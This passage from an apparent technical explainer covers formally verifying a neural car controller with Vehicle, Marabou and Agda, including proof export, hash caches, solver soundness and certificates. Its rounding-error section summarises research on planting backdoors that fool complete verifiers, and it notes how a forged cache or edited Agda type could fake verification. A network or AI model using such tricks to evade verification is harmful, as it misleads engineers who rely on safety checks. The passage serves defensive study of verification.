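The compiler also tries to keep the number of network copies small. A specification may mention the network several times, for instance to require that a larger input never produces a smaller output. Each mention adds a copy to the query, and solving time may grow exponentially with the number of copies. Vehicle merges two copies when it can show that their inputs are equal.

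### How Marabou searches for a solution

In the networks that Marabou usually handles, most units apply a function called a ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The weighted sums and both queries for the car are linear, so the ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the problem. Each ReLU has two linear cases, one where the incoming sum is at least 0 and the unit returns it, and one where the sum is at most 0 and the unit returns 0. Once the solver has fixed a case for every unit, only linear inequalities remain, and linear programming can decide whether they have a solution. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) describe the overall strategy as branch and bound, in which the solver splits the problem into cases and discards any that cannot contain a solution.

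A network with two ReLU units is enough to show this. Let

a = max(0, x0 − 0.25), b = max(0, x1), y0 = 8b − 16a.

Since x1 is at least 0.09375, b always equals x1 and needs no split. The sum inside a can have either sign, so the solver considers two cases:

- If x0 ≥ 0.25, then y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 equals 4, and neither query has a solution.
- If x0 ≤ 0.25, then a is 0 and the same expression equals 16x0, which ranges from 1.5 to 4. The query for a low output has solutions, among them x0 = 0.125 and x1 = 0.25.

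Vehicle converts such a solution back into metres. In this case, the previous reading was −2, the current one is −3, and the network returns 2, but ψ requires an output between 2.75 and 5.25. The car is drifting outwards and the network steers it back too weakly.

Removing the 0.25 from a and adding 4 to y0 would give the ideal controller, so two units are enough for this task. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) built the 20,000-node controller in TensorFlow and report that its weights are all different and none is zero, so it is not a small network padded with repeated or inactive parts.

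If all 20,000 nodes were ReLUs, there would be 2 to the power of 20,000 combinations of cases, but the solver examines only a small fraction of them. Bounds on the inputs fix many units in advance, as they did for b, and a contradiction after a few choices eliminates every combination that includes those choices. Having only two inputs also helps a great deal. In a single layer, each unit switches between its cases along a straight line in the square of possible inputs, and 20,000 lines cut a plane into at most about 200 million pieces. Three layers can produce more. A controller with twenty inputs and far fewer nodes might still be harder to verify, so the node count is a poor guide to which other controllers Marabou could handle.

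### Properties that Vehicle rejects

Vehicle's language can express more than Marabou can check. Marabou accepts linear constraints and looks for one set of values that satisfies them, so Vehicle reports an error if a property multiplies two unknown quantities or mixes "for all" with "there exists" in a nested statement. It also needs an embedding that it can invert. An engineer can sometimes get round these limits by rewriting the property:

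| Intended property or input | Obstacle | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| The output times the current reading is negative, so the car always steers towards the centre | Product of two unknowns | Require a negative output for positive readings and a positive output for negative ones |
| There is some limit c that the output never exceeds | "There exists" followed by "for all" | Make c a parameter and supply its value |
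| The network receives the sine of an angle | Linear algebra cannot recover the angle | State the property in terms of the sine |

Other properties cannot be rewritten this way. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) point out in their seminar slides, *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, that specifications for physical systems often come from the laws of physics, which are seldom linear. They propose connecting Vehicle to a solver that accepts non-linear constraints. The compiler's algorithm can already process non-linear constraints on the physical variables, according to Daggitt and colleagues (2024), but few network verifiers can solve the resulting queries.

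The current version of that paper targets VNN-LIB 2.0, whose queries can declare more than one network. A shared format should make it easier to add other solvers, but a June 2026 copy of Vehicle's GitHub README lists Marabou as the only verifier, so in practice Marabou's limits also apply to Vehicle.

Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, where a message of just "non-linear" would be of little help. Vehicle finds the cause by running its type checker a second time with different rules. For multiplication, these rules label each number as either a constant or dependent on an unknown. A constant times an unknown is still linear, but the product of two unknowns is not. If the whole property is non-linear, the compiler can trace the checker's derivation back to the multiplication responsible and show that line to the user. A similar set of rules tracks quantifiers. *Compiling Higher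 Order Specifications to SMT Solvers* (2023), which presents the method, describes the check as an under-approximation, meaning that it may reject some properties that the solver could have handled.

### Training towards ψ

To have Vehicle turn ψ into a loss function for training, the user names the specification file, the property and a differentiable logic. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for replacing "true" and "false" with numbers that change smoothly enough to guide training. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) list five such logics, including DL2, in which an inequality contributes roughly the amount by which the network violates it. A deviation of 0.9 from the ideal output would add nothing to the car's loss, while a deviation of 1.5 would add 0.25. The rest of the training program stays the same, and an engineer can combine this loss with an ordinary one or use it to adjust an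 already trained network.

A loss of zero still does not establish ψ, because the formula contains "for all readings" and a training program can evaluate only finitely many. Vehicle therefore draws a sample. The two-unit network above violates ψ only when the current reading lies between −3.25 and −2.625, just under a tenth of the allowed range. Ten readings chosen at random would all miss that strip more than a third of the time, and the loss would be zero. A thousand random readings would miss a strip a hundred times narrower about as often. For formulas without quantifiers, a differentiable logic should at least ensure that zero loss means "true". Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that sampling breaks this rule, and they leave open what rule should replace it.

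Training may also stop before the loss reaches zero, or reduce violations in one region while creating new ones elsewhere. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) consider it an open problem to train a network that is guaranteed to satisfy its specification. Marabou checks the readings that the sample missed, and its counterexamples show the engineer where further training is needed.

### How far the compilation is proved correct

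An error in the compiler could produce a query that is easier to pass than ψ. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) say they have defined a formal semantics, a mathematical account of what each expression means, for Vehicle's core language and the languages of its loss functions and solver queries. They report Agda proofs that the translations from the core language into the other two are sound and that their outputs are logically equivalent "in some general sense", so that training and verification target the same property.

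The published description of the Agda code is more modest. vehicle-lang's *Vehicle Formalisation* covers MiniVehicle, a core subset of Vehicle, and a procedure that reduces its expressions to constraints for a solver. MiniVehicle includes functions, linear arithmetic, logical conditions and if-then-else. According to a March 2025 copy of the README, it lacks quantifiers and uninterpreted functions (functions known only by their type). The car's specification needs both, since ψ begins with "for all" and Vehicle treats the controller as an uninterpreted function. The README may lag behind the code, but the VNN-LIB paper suggests that a real gap remains.

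Daggitt and colleagues (2024) give an informal argument for the full compilation algorithm and leave a formal proof to future work. Nearly every step rewrites one part of the formula in isolation, so a reader can check each separately. The exception is the step that replaces a use of the network with new variables and moves the equation for the network's input to another part of the formula. They argue that the move is harmless because the equation restricts only a variable the compiler has just introduced. This argument is plausible, and it holds for the car's queries, which are one simple case.

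Even a complete proof of the algorithm would not cover Vehicle's compiler, because the compiler is written in Haskell and the Agda proofs are about a mathematical model of the language. A bug in the Haskell code could produce a wrong query even if every theorem about the model is true. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) therefore count the compiler as part of the trusted base.

For the car, nobody has to trust Vehicle on this point, because the algebra above proves premise 2. An engineer could repeat the algebra in Agda and compare the result with the query files that Vehicle writes to disk. For a network with thousands of inputs, that comparison is impractical, but tests can still expose some errors. False alarms are easy to detect, because the engineer can run the network on the reported readings and check whether it violates ψ. A query that no network can fail is more dangerous, since the result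 looks like a successful proof. One precaution is to submit a network that ought to fail. A network that always returns 0 violates ψ when the car has moved from 1 to 2, and in normalised numbers the expression in the query is then 7, well above 5.25. If Vehicle reported that this network was safe, the query would be wrong. This test would catch a contradictory range of readings, but it could miss a range that was only slightly too narrow.

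## How the verifier's answer enters Agda

When Marabou finds no solution to either of the car's queries, Vehicle can generate an Agda file containing the statement that the network satisfies ψ. The proof about the car imports this interface file and uses the statement as a lemma. Premise 3 of the combined argument is that the statement matches what Marabou established and concerns the network file Marabou examined. Agda cannot check this premise itself. It accepts the lemma because another program reports success, so the value of the theorem depends on what that program compares.

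### The interface file

The user creates the file with the command `vehicle export`, which takes the name of the proof assistant and the location of the stored verification result. The listing below is a simplified version of the file that Daggitt and colleagues (2026) print for the car. It omits most imports and shows tensor operations as ordinary arithmetic.

```
{-# OPTIONS --allow-exec #-}
open import Vehicle
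module WindControllerSpec where

InputVector : Set
InputVector = Tensor ℚ (2 ∷ [])

currentSensor : Fin 2
currentSensor = # 0
previousSensor : Fin 2
previousSensor = # 1

OutputVector : Set
OutputVector = Tensor ℚ (1 ∷ [])

velocity : Fin 1
velocity = # 0

postulate controller : InputVector → OutputVector

normalise : InputVector → InputVector
normalise x = foreach (λ i → (x ! i + 4) ÷ 8)

SafeInput : InputVector → Set
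SafeInput x = All (λ i → - 13/4 ≤ x ! i × x ! i ≤ 13/4)

SafeOutput : InputVector → Set
SafeOutput x =
  let y = controller (normalise x) ! velocity
      d = y + 2 * x ! currentSensor - x ! previousSensor
  in  - 5/4 < d × d < 5/4

abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkSpecification record
    { cache = "examples/windController/verificationResult" }
```

The option `--allow-exec` in the first line lets Agda run other programs while it checks the file. According to Agda's source-code documentation, a system call without this option raises an error. The program must also be on a list in the user's home directory. An example in Agda's standard library calls the Unix program `expr`, and it type-checks only after the user has added `/usr/bin/expr` to that list. Without such limits, checking a stranger's proof could run any program on the user's computer. The list doesn't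 guarantee that a program is sound, however. If someone replaced Vehicle with a program that always reported success, Agda would accept its reports in the same way.

The next few definitions set the sizes of the input and output. `Fin 2` is a type with exactly two members, so a reference to a third sensor reading would not type-check. The network's numbers have type ℚ, the rationals, although the specification may use `Real`.

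The line that begins with `postulate` declares `controller` without defining it. Agda therefore treats `controller` as some function that takes two numbers and returns one, and cannot compute any of its outputs. Only the cache, not the interface file, records the name and location of the ONNX file.

`normalise`, `SafeInput` and `SafeOutput` repeat the Vehicle specification almost word for word, with 3.25 written as 13/4 and 1.25 as 5/4. A person can compare the exported statement with the specification, even when a network's queries are too long to read.

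In this file, `controller` stands for the bare network, which takes normalised numbers. The user's model of the car must apply `normalise` to the two readings before it calls `controller`, and Agda checks that the result meets the condition the induction needs. If the user passed the readings in the wrong order, `safe` would not imply that condition, and the proof would fail.

The last declaration, `safe`, has type ψ. Its definition is a call to `checkSpecification` with the location of the cache, in place of a proof of ψ. The keyword `abstract` hides the definition of `safe` from other files, so the rest of the development can use the lemma but cannot depend on how Vehicle supplied it.

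### The macro behind `safe`

`checkSpecification` is a macro, a program that runs during type-checking and writes part of another program. The *Reflection* chapter of Agda's user manual describes how macros work. When Agda reaches a macro where it expects a proof, it creates a hole whose type is the statement to prove. It then runs the macro on a representation of the hole, and the macro should fill the hole with a term of that type. An ordinary proof-writing macro builds the term from existing lemmas, and Agda checks it as it would a handwritten proof.

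No macro could prove `safe` from existing lemmas alone. Such a proof could use only the type of `controller`, so it would work for every function of that type, but the function that always returns 0 violates ψ. The macro must therefore fill the hole with a term that rests on a further assumption. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) describe Vehicle's output as postulates linked to the network by hashes.

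Before the macro supplies the assumption, it runs the command `vehicle validate` on the cache, according to the Vehicle manual's page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* (interactive theorem prover, another name for a proof assistant). This command looks up the stored result and compares the network file with its recorded hash. It does not run Marabou again. If it did, the user could not work on the Agda file until Marabou finished, and Agda users often run the type-checker several times a minute. Marabou took about 20 seconds to answer the car's two queries on a mid-range laptop, and queries about large networks can take hours or days.

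Once the macro has finished, Agda can check everything that follows from `safe`, including the induction over the list of observations. But Agda has not read the network file or Marabou's queries, and it accepts `safe` only because the macro did not fail.

The macro also leaves a gap on the Agda side, because it passes Vehicle only the cache's location. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) note that a careless or malicious user could change the type of `safe` in the Agda file and Vehicle could not detect it. Changing 5/4 to 1/8 in `SafeOutput` would make Agda accept a much stronger property than the one Marabou checked, and replacing the whole statement with a contradiction would make Agda accept a proof of anything. Vehicle stores a hash of the generated Agda code, but an Agda macro cannot determine which file it is running in, so Vehicle cannot locate the file and hash it again.

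The 2022 paper expresses hope for a change in Agda that would close this gap. The file printed in 2026 begins with a warning not to modify it by hand. A stronger precaution is to run `vehicle export` again before relying on the theorem and compare the new file with the one the proof imports. The comparison should include the last lines, because if a user exports a specification without naming a cache, Vehicle turns each property into a plain postulate, which Agda accepts without calling Vehicle.

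### What the hash can detect

The cache contains the tree of solver queries, the result of each query, and the location and hash of every network and dataset used in them. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight in the network changes the hash, except with negligible probability. So if an engineer retrains the network and saves it over the old file, `vehicle validate` detects that the hashes differ, and the Agda proof should fail until Marabou has verified the new network.

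| Event | Does the hash reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer retrains or replaces the network file | Yes, the next time the macro runs |
| Marabou misses a counterexample | No, because the cache stores Marabou's answer as it stands |
| Someone writes a false result and a matching hash into the cache | No |
| The car runs a different network file | No, because the hash belongs to the file on the developer's disk |

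Agda stores the results of type-checking, and Vehicle's manual warns that Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the interface file or when that file's contents change. Retraining changes the ONNX file but not the Agda code, so Agda may keep accepting the old result. Within a single session, according to the manual, Agda will not detect the change. A final build should delete Agda's stored results and check everything from the beginning.

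These hashes protect against accidents much better than against forgery. Anyone who can edit the cache can also compute another network's hash and record that network as verified. A digital signature from the machine that ran Marabou would make forgery harder, but it would not help if that machine had recorded a wrong answer.

The recorded hash can also be used to check the network on the deployed car, but an engineer has to hash the network file on the device and compare the result with the hash in the cache. This works only if the device runs the same ONNX file, since converting it to another format changes the hash even if every weight stays the same.

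Daggitt and colleagues (2025) are exploring certificates, which a proof assistant could check, as a replacement for the hashes.

### Postulates, axioms and locales

The other three proof assistants import the same property in different ways:

| Proof assistant | The network | The property | Link to the cache, according to Daggitt and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Postulate | Lemma supplied by a macro | Yes |
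| Rocq | `Parameter` | `Axiom` | Yes |
| Imandra | Opaque function | `axiom` | No |
| Isabelle/HOL | Fixed parameter of a locale | Assumption of the locale | No |

An axiom in Rocq or Imandra has the same logical effect as an Agda postulate. The proof assistant accepts the statement without proof and lets later proofs use it. It is unclear whether Rocq has a link to the cache. The 2026 paper lists one, but Vehicle's manual says there is none and that users must make sure the exported file is up to date. The manual may be outdated, since it describes an older version of the Rocq tensor library than the paper does. However, the Rocq file printed in the paper states `safe` as a bare axiom, with no call to Vehicle. The export command takes a cache as input, so the link may operate only during export. Until this is clearer, it is safer for a Rocq user to assume that Rocq will still accept the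 proof after the network is retrained, and to export the file again after every change.

In Isabelle/HOL, the assumption instead goes into a locale, a named context with fixed parameters and assumptions about them. For the car, the parameter is `controller` and the assumption is ψ. Proofs inside the locale can use both. Outside the locale, each theorem has the assumption as a condition, so the safety theorem becomes "for every `controller` that satisfies ψ, the car stays on the road." Daggitt and colleagues (2026) chose locales so that Vehicle would not add unproved axioms to the whole Isabelle development. If a solver later produced a proof that Isabelle could check, the user could apply the locale's theorems unchanged to a concrete network.

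The locale keeps the assumption visible, but its theorem is not automatically connected to a network file. With the Agda macro, the build can fail when the network changes, but the final theorem looks unconditional, so a reader who doesn't open the interface file may overlook the assumption.

### A theorem about every controller and a theorem about `controller`

An Agda user can combine the advantages of both by proving two theorems. The first takes the controller as an argument:

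`general : ∀ f → Safe f → ∀ xs → All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState f xs)`

Here `Safe f` is ψ for the function f, and `finalState` takes the controller as an extra argument. The statement is premise 1 of the combined argument. It holds whether or not a network has been trained, and accepting it requires no trust in Vehicle or Marabou.

The second theorem, `finalState-onRoad`, is the one in the Vehicle papers. It takes no `f` because its `finalState` uses the postulated `controller`. Its proof depends on `safe`, and therefore on everything that happened before the macro accepted the cache. A user who has proved `general` obtains the second theorem by applying `general` to `controller`, its conversions, and `safe`.

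Running Agda with its `--safe` option, which is unrelated to the lemma of the same name, can confirm that the first theorem contains no hidden assumptions. According to Agda's *Index of options*, a page about an early release, `--safe` disables postulates and certain options that weaken Agda's checks. The chapter on reflection adds that a macro's attempt to declare a postulate fails under this option. The general theorem should pass because it uses only induction and arithmetic on rational numbers, but the interface file cannot, since it postulates `controller`.

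Placing the two theorems in separate files makes the dependence easy to inspect. The first file, checked with `--safe`, would contain the model of the car and nearly all of the proof. The second would import the first and the interface file and join them in a few lines. A sceptical reader could then rely on Agda's check of the first file and concentrate on the second.

The postulated theorem's advantage over the general one is practical, not logical. If the macro runs whenever it should, the build fails when an engineer retrains the network without verifying it again, whereas the general theorem alone would give no warning.

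### What a false "verified" does to the logic

If a bug made Vehicle report that a network satisfies ψ when it does not, Agda would contain a postulate that is false of the real network. In the car example, this postulate would not make Agda's logic inconsistent, so it would not make every statement provable.

The postulates are consistent as long as Agda itself is, whatever the real network does, because some function satisfies ψ. One such function is y − 2x in metres, or 4 + 8x1 − 16x0 in the normalised numbers of the interface file, where x0 and x1 are the current and previous readings. A user could delete the postulates, define `controller` by this formula and prove `safe` by algebra, since the expression that must lie between −5/4 and 5/4 is then always 0. Every later proof would still type-check, because none of them uses anything else about `controller`. Any contradiction derived from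 the postulates could therefore also be derived in Agda without them.

Suppose the falsely verified network always returns 0, so a steadily strengthening wind blows the modelled car off the road. The theorem `finalState-onRoad` is still provable, and no contradiction appears in Agda, because `controller` can stand for the ideal function there. But the theorem is no longer about the network in the file. No Agda proof could reveal this, but simulating the car with the actual network would reveal it within three steps.

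Inconsistency can arise if no function satisfies the exported property. A small mistake in the embedding would be enough to cause this. Suppose the specification fed the current reading into both of the network's inputs and left out the previous reading. When the current reading is 0, ψ requires an output between 2 and 4.5 if the previous reading is 3.25, and between −4.5 and −2 if it is −3.25. The network receives the same inputs in both cases, so it must return the same output. Agda could then use `safe` to prove that one number is both greater than 2 and less than −2, and from that prove anything.

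Marabou should reject every network for such a property, so the contradiction would normally reach Agda only if the solver also gave a wrong answer or the query was also faulty. When a user exports without a cache, however, the slip alone is enough, because Vehicle exports the property as a postulate whether or not any network satisfies it.

An axiom about constants alone contains no unknown function that could be reinterpreted to make it true. In the Rocq file for the drug-dosing device, Vehicle defines the absorption and elimination rates as 9/2 and 7/2 and adds an axiom that they differ. With these values the axiom is true, and Rocq could prove it by calculation. If both rates were 7/2 and a false "verified" let the export go ahead, the axiom would state that 7/2 differs from itself, and Rocq could derive any conclusion from it, including that every dose is safe. Exporting such statements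 as lemmas with computed proofs would be safer, because the proof of a false one would fail immediately.

For properties of networks, a user can rule out inconsistency by proving in Agda that at least one function satisfies the exported statement. For the car, the formula above is such a function, and the proof takes a few lines. A more complicated ψ may need more work, but the function doesn't have to be a good controller or resemble the network.

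### The translation from Vehicle to Agda

The exported statement must also mean in Agda what it means in Vehicle. The main difficulty is that Vehicle has one type for true-or-false expressions, `Bool`, while Agda has two ways to represent them. Agda can use a Boolean, which is a value that a program can compute, or a proposition, which is a type, such as the one declared for `safe`. The condition of an if-then-else must be a Boolean, because the program must compute which branch to take. A statement about all readings must be a proposition, because Agda cannot compute its truth when `controller` has no definition.

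Vehicle runs its type-checker again to choose between the two, as it does to find non-linear properties. If the specification defines a negation function and uses it once inside an if-condition and once around a "for all", the compiler produces two versions of that function. If a quantifier appears inside an if-condition, neither choice is valid, and the compiler should report an error. Making users mark the difference themselves would have been simpler, but Daggitt and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid this because the distinction may be unfamiliar to machine learning practitioners.

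Their paper includes a soundness theorem for this step. If the translation of a well-typed specification succeeds, the result is also well-typed and differs from the original only in its true-or-false expressions, each of which becomes one or more expressions with the same meaning. The proof, a short argument on paper, assumes that the implementations of the type-checker, the constraint solvers and the pass that replaces general definitions with specific ones are sound. Those components carry out nearly all of the translation, so the theorem supports the design of the step but gives little protection against programming errors in it.

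The theorem also ends at an intermediate language. A further Haskell function turns that language into the text of an Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra file, and each proof assistant needs a library that defines tensors and other operations. The 2026 paper gives their sizes in lines of code:

| Proof assistant | Tensor library | Other library code | Haskell code in Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | 192 | 204 | 772 |
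| Rocq | 939 | 219 | 720 |
| Isabelle/HOL | 783 | 178 | 981 |
| Imandra | 1,055 | 684 | 862 |

The Agda-specific code is fewer than 1,200 lines, which one person could review. Agda checks that the library is well-typed, but a reviewer has to confirm that its operations mean the same as Vehicle's. Vehicle's code for training and verification is far larger. The theorem about the car doesn't depend on the training code, because Marabou checks the finished network, but it does depend on Marabou and on the code that writes the queries and stores the results.

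Daggitt and colleagues (2026) think a mismatch between Vehicle and a proof assistant is unlikely because Vehicle's language is small and because each specification contains only concrete types and explicit operations by the time it is exported. Both reasons are persuasive for the car, whose exported property consists of a few linear inequalities. But Vehicle does differ from Isabelle/HOL, whose tensor types do not record a tensor's shape. Adding two tensors of different shapes gives an unspecified value in Isabelle/HOL, whereas Vehicle would report a type error. The translation is safe only because Vehicle's type-checker has already ruled out such additions.

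The proof about the car would catch a translation error only if the error made the exported property too weak for the induction. If Marabou had checked a tolerance of 1.25 but the exported tolerance were 12.5, `safe` would be too weak and the proof would fail. If the exported tolerance were 0.125, the proof would still succeed, because this stronger property implies everything the induction needs, even though Marabou never established it. Anyone reviewing the interface file should therefore look especially for input ranges that are wider than in the specification and output limits that are tighter.

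### Agda's own checker

Agda's type-checker is also part of the trusted base, and it has had soundness bugs, which allow a user to prove a false statement. The developers' public issue tracker has a label for them. One well-known case involved sized types, an optional feature that helps Agda check that a program terminates, but which also made it possible to prove a contradiction. Rocq and Isabelle limit this risk by checking every proof with a comparatively small kernel. Agda has no such separate kernel, so errors in a larger part of its code can make it accept a false proof.

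The interface file printed in 2026 lists Agda 2.6.2 in its header, but the July manual from Agda (2026) covers release 2.9.0. A user who stays with 2.6.2 misses any soundness fixes made since then.

A bug in Agda is probably the smallest concern for the car proof. Soundness bugs tend to involve unusual combinations of advanced features, while this proof needs only induction over a list and linear arithmetic. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) also proved the car theorem in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, whose checkers have separate code and different logics, so a false induction would have had to pass all four checkers. The four proofs don't independently support the imported property, because they all rely on the same specification, compiler and answer from Marabou.

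## Whether the verifier's answer is right

Premise 4 of the combined argument is that Marabou is right when it reports that no counterexample exists. An engineer can test a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that none exists includes no input to test.

Three separate claims have to hold for such a report to be correct:

- The algorithm is sound over the real numbers, so if every case it examines ends in a contradiction, the query has no solution.
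- The program carries out that algorithm without bugs.
- Rounding in the program's arithmetic does not change the verdict.

Marabou's algorithm is sound and complete, because splitting each ReLU into its two cases covers every possibility. The known failures of network verifiers come from bugs and rounding errors in their implementations.

### Rounding errors

Network verifiers calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, because exact fractions would be too slow. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) is 2^53 + 2, so 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. A program that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 from left to right therefore gets 0 instead of 1. Someone could use this error to hide harmful behaviour in a network. A unit whose exact value is 1 would turn the behaviour on, but the verifier would compute that value as 0.

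Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks for which a complete solver gave wrong answers because of rounding. They also gave a method for inserting a backdoor that exploits this into an existing network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses that method against newer verifiers, with "detector" neurons that react to the precision or order of the calculations on a particular machine.

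Complete solvers are more exposed to rounding error than range-based ones. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compares a complete solver, MIPVerify, with a range-based one, CROWN, on 32 test images and 32 altered versions that it calls "quasi-safe". MIPVerify certified the network as robust on all 64, although its verdict on the altered images depended on rounding error. CROWN certified 29 of the originals and none of the altered images. A range-based solver overestimates how far the output can move, so it certifies a network only when there is some margin, and small rounding errors seldom exceed that margin. Jia and Rinard could still fool such solvers with a network designed for the purpose.

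A hidden switch is mainly a concern for a team that buys its controller rather than training it, and unusually large weights are a warning sign. To guard against ordinary rounding errors, the engineer can have Marabou check a slightly stronger property than the proof needs, such as a tolerance of 1.24 for readings up to 3.26. The original property then holds if the accumulated error is below 0.01. This margin would not protect against a hidden switch, because its designer can make the error as large as they choose.

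### Bugs found with planted counterexamples

Bugs in a network verifier are hard to find because on difficult queries nobody knows the right answer. At the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, Marabou reported every instance of a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, as verified. No other tool found a counterexample, but Marabou's answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver it called.

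In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty by training networks with counterexamples chosen in advance. They generated random data points, each with one of two labels, and for half of the points picked a nearby input that the network should misclassify. They then trained the network to misclassify these inputs and to classify all other inputs close to the data correctly. Correct classification of the other inputs matters because most solvers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, and a solver that found the planted input would never start its proof. The researchers kept only the counterexamples that survived much stronger searches than the solvers use. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, and any solver that reported "verified" on one of these instances was wrong.

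| Solver | False "verified" verdicts | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 of 10 or 7 of 10, depending on how it split cases | Two networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 of 10 or 4 of 10, depending on how it split cases | The same two networks |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 30 | One network with tanh units, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None | Could not process the transformers |
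| PyRAT | None | Could not process the transformers |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap and silently computed wrong bounds when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause remains unknown.

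No solver gave a false verdict on the fully connected ReLU networks, the type most like a small controller, or on convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. This is encouraging for the car, but a solver that runs out of time also avoids giving a false verdict, and the 2024 version of Marabou may have avoided some this way. Within a limit of 100 seconds, it proved only 45% of the instances without a planted counterexample for the smallest convolutional networks, and 22.5% for the next size up.

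### Errors in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, so entrants have a strong incentive to avoid errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still report some incorrect results. The table gives the counts for the main track. A dash means the tool was not ranked that year.

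| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of one millionth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These counts include both false "verified" verdicts and cases where a tool reported a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, with by far the most errors, is an early version that its developer describes as unfinished. However, the organisers can only detect a false "verified" if another tool finds a counterexample, so the true number could be higher. The best tools have a very low known error rate. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones.

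The two columns for 2025 come from the same runs. The organisers noticed that a counterexample could violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. The second scoring added 433 errors across five tools, and each tool's count of correct "verified" verdicts fell by the number of errors it gained. So all 433 were "verified" verdicts contradicted only by borderline counterexamples.

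A tolerance can be unfair to a correct solver because it changes the property being checked. If a property holds exactly but fails once the limits move by a millionth, two contradictory answers both count as right. For 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still received points, but the result did not count against a tool that had answered "verified". Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because their reference program also rounds.

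Marabou, the solver that Vehicle uses, does not appear in the rankings for either year. The competition results therefore show how often solvers of this kind err, but give no recent figure for Marabou.

### A certificate for one ReLU

A certificate lets users check a verdict without trusting the solver that produced it. In it, the solver records why each case is impossible, and a much simpler program, the checker, repeats only those steps.

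Consider a network with a single ReLU, y = max(0, x), and inputs between −1 and 1. The query asks whether y can be at least 2. It cannot, and the proof has two cases. In each one, we write the constraints as expressions that cannot be negative and add them up:

| Case | Expressions that cannot be negative | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0, so y = x | 1 − x, y − 2, x − y | −1 |
| x ≤ 0, so y = 0 | y − 2, 0 − y | −2 |

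In the top row, 1 − x cannot be negative because x is at most 1, y − 2 cannot be negative because of the query, and x − y is exactly 0. If some x and y met all three constraints, the sum of these three expressions would be at least 0. But the variables cancel and the sum is −1, so no such x and y exist. The other row works the same way.

This method always works if the constraints are multiplied by suitable numbers before they are added. The multiplier of an inequality cannot be negative, while that of an equation can be any number. In the example, every multiplier is 1. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some choice of multipliers makes the variables cancel and leaves a negative number.

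The certificate is a tree. Its root contains the query, the tree branches where the solver split a ReLU into two cases, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers. A checker has to confirm that every branching corresponds to a ReLU in the query and do the sum at each leaf, which requires no search.

Marabou stores the leaves more compactly, keeping multipliers only for the equations. It writes the ReLU with an extra variable a = y − x, which gives the equation y − x − a = 0, and in the case x ≥ 0 the value of a is 0. Multiplying the equation by −1 gives x + a − y = 0. Since x is at most 1, a is 0 and y is at least 2, the left side is at most 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so it cannot be 0. The signs of the terms determine which limits the checker uses, so this leaf needs only one number, the multiplier.

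The result is also more sensitive to rounding when the negative number is closer to zero. An error of a billionth could make a sum of −0.0000000001 non-negative, but not a sum of −1. A checker needs exact arithmetic when the sum is that close to zero.

### Certificates from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou. Marabou's linear solver adds multiples of equations to one another, so the program can get the multipliers by recording what it adds. Some of Marabou's shortcuts do not follow from linear equations alone. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input must also be at most 5. The certificate stores such a step as a lemma and names the rule behind it.

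The researchers tested the method on 45 networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, checking four properties of each, for 180 queries. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of the queries and recorded a certificate for each of these, which added 5.7% to its running time on average. Of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates, 77 failed the check, and these were spread across 16 certificates. The researchers gave each faulty leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that the case was impossible.

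Marabou's verdicts were therefore right even where its reasoning was wrong. This is the most direct evidence for premise 4 on small ReLU networks, but the researchers switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record their steps, so the results don't cover its usual configuration. The checker itself also had no correctness proof. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe a built-in checker that runs automatically in certificate mode, but they note that this mode still supports only some of Marabou's features.

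### A checker proved correct in Imandra

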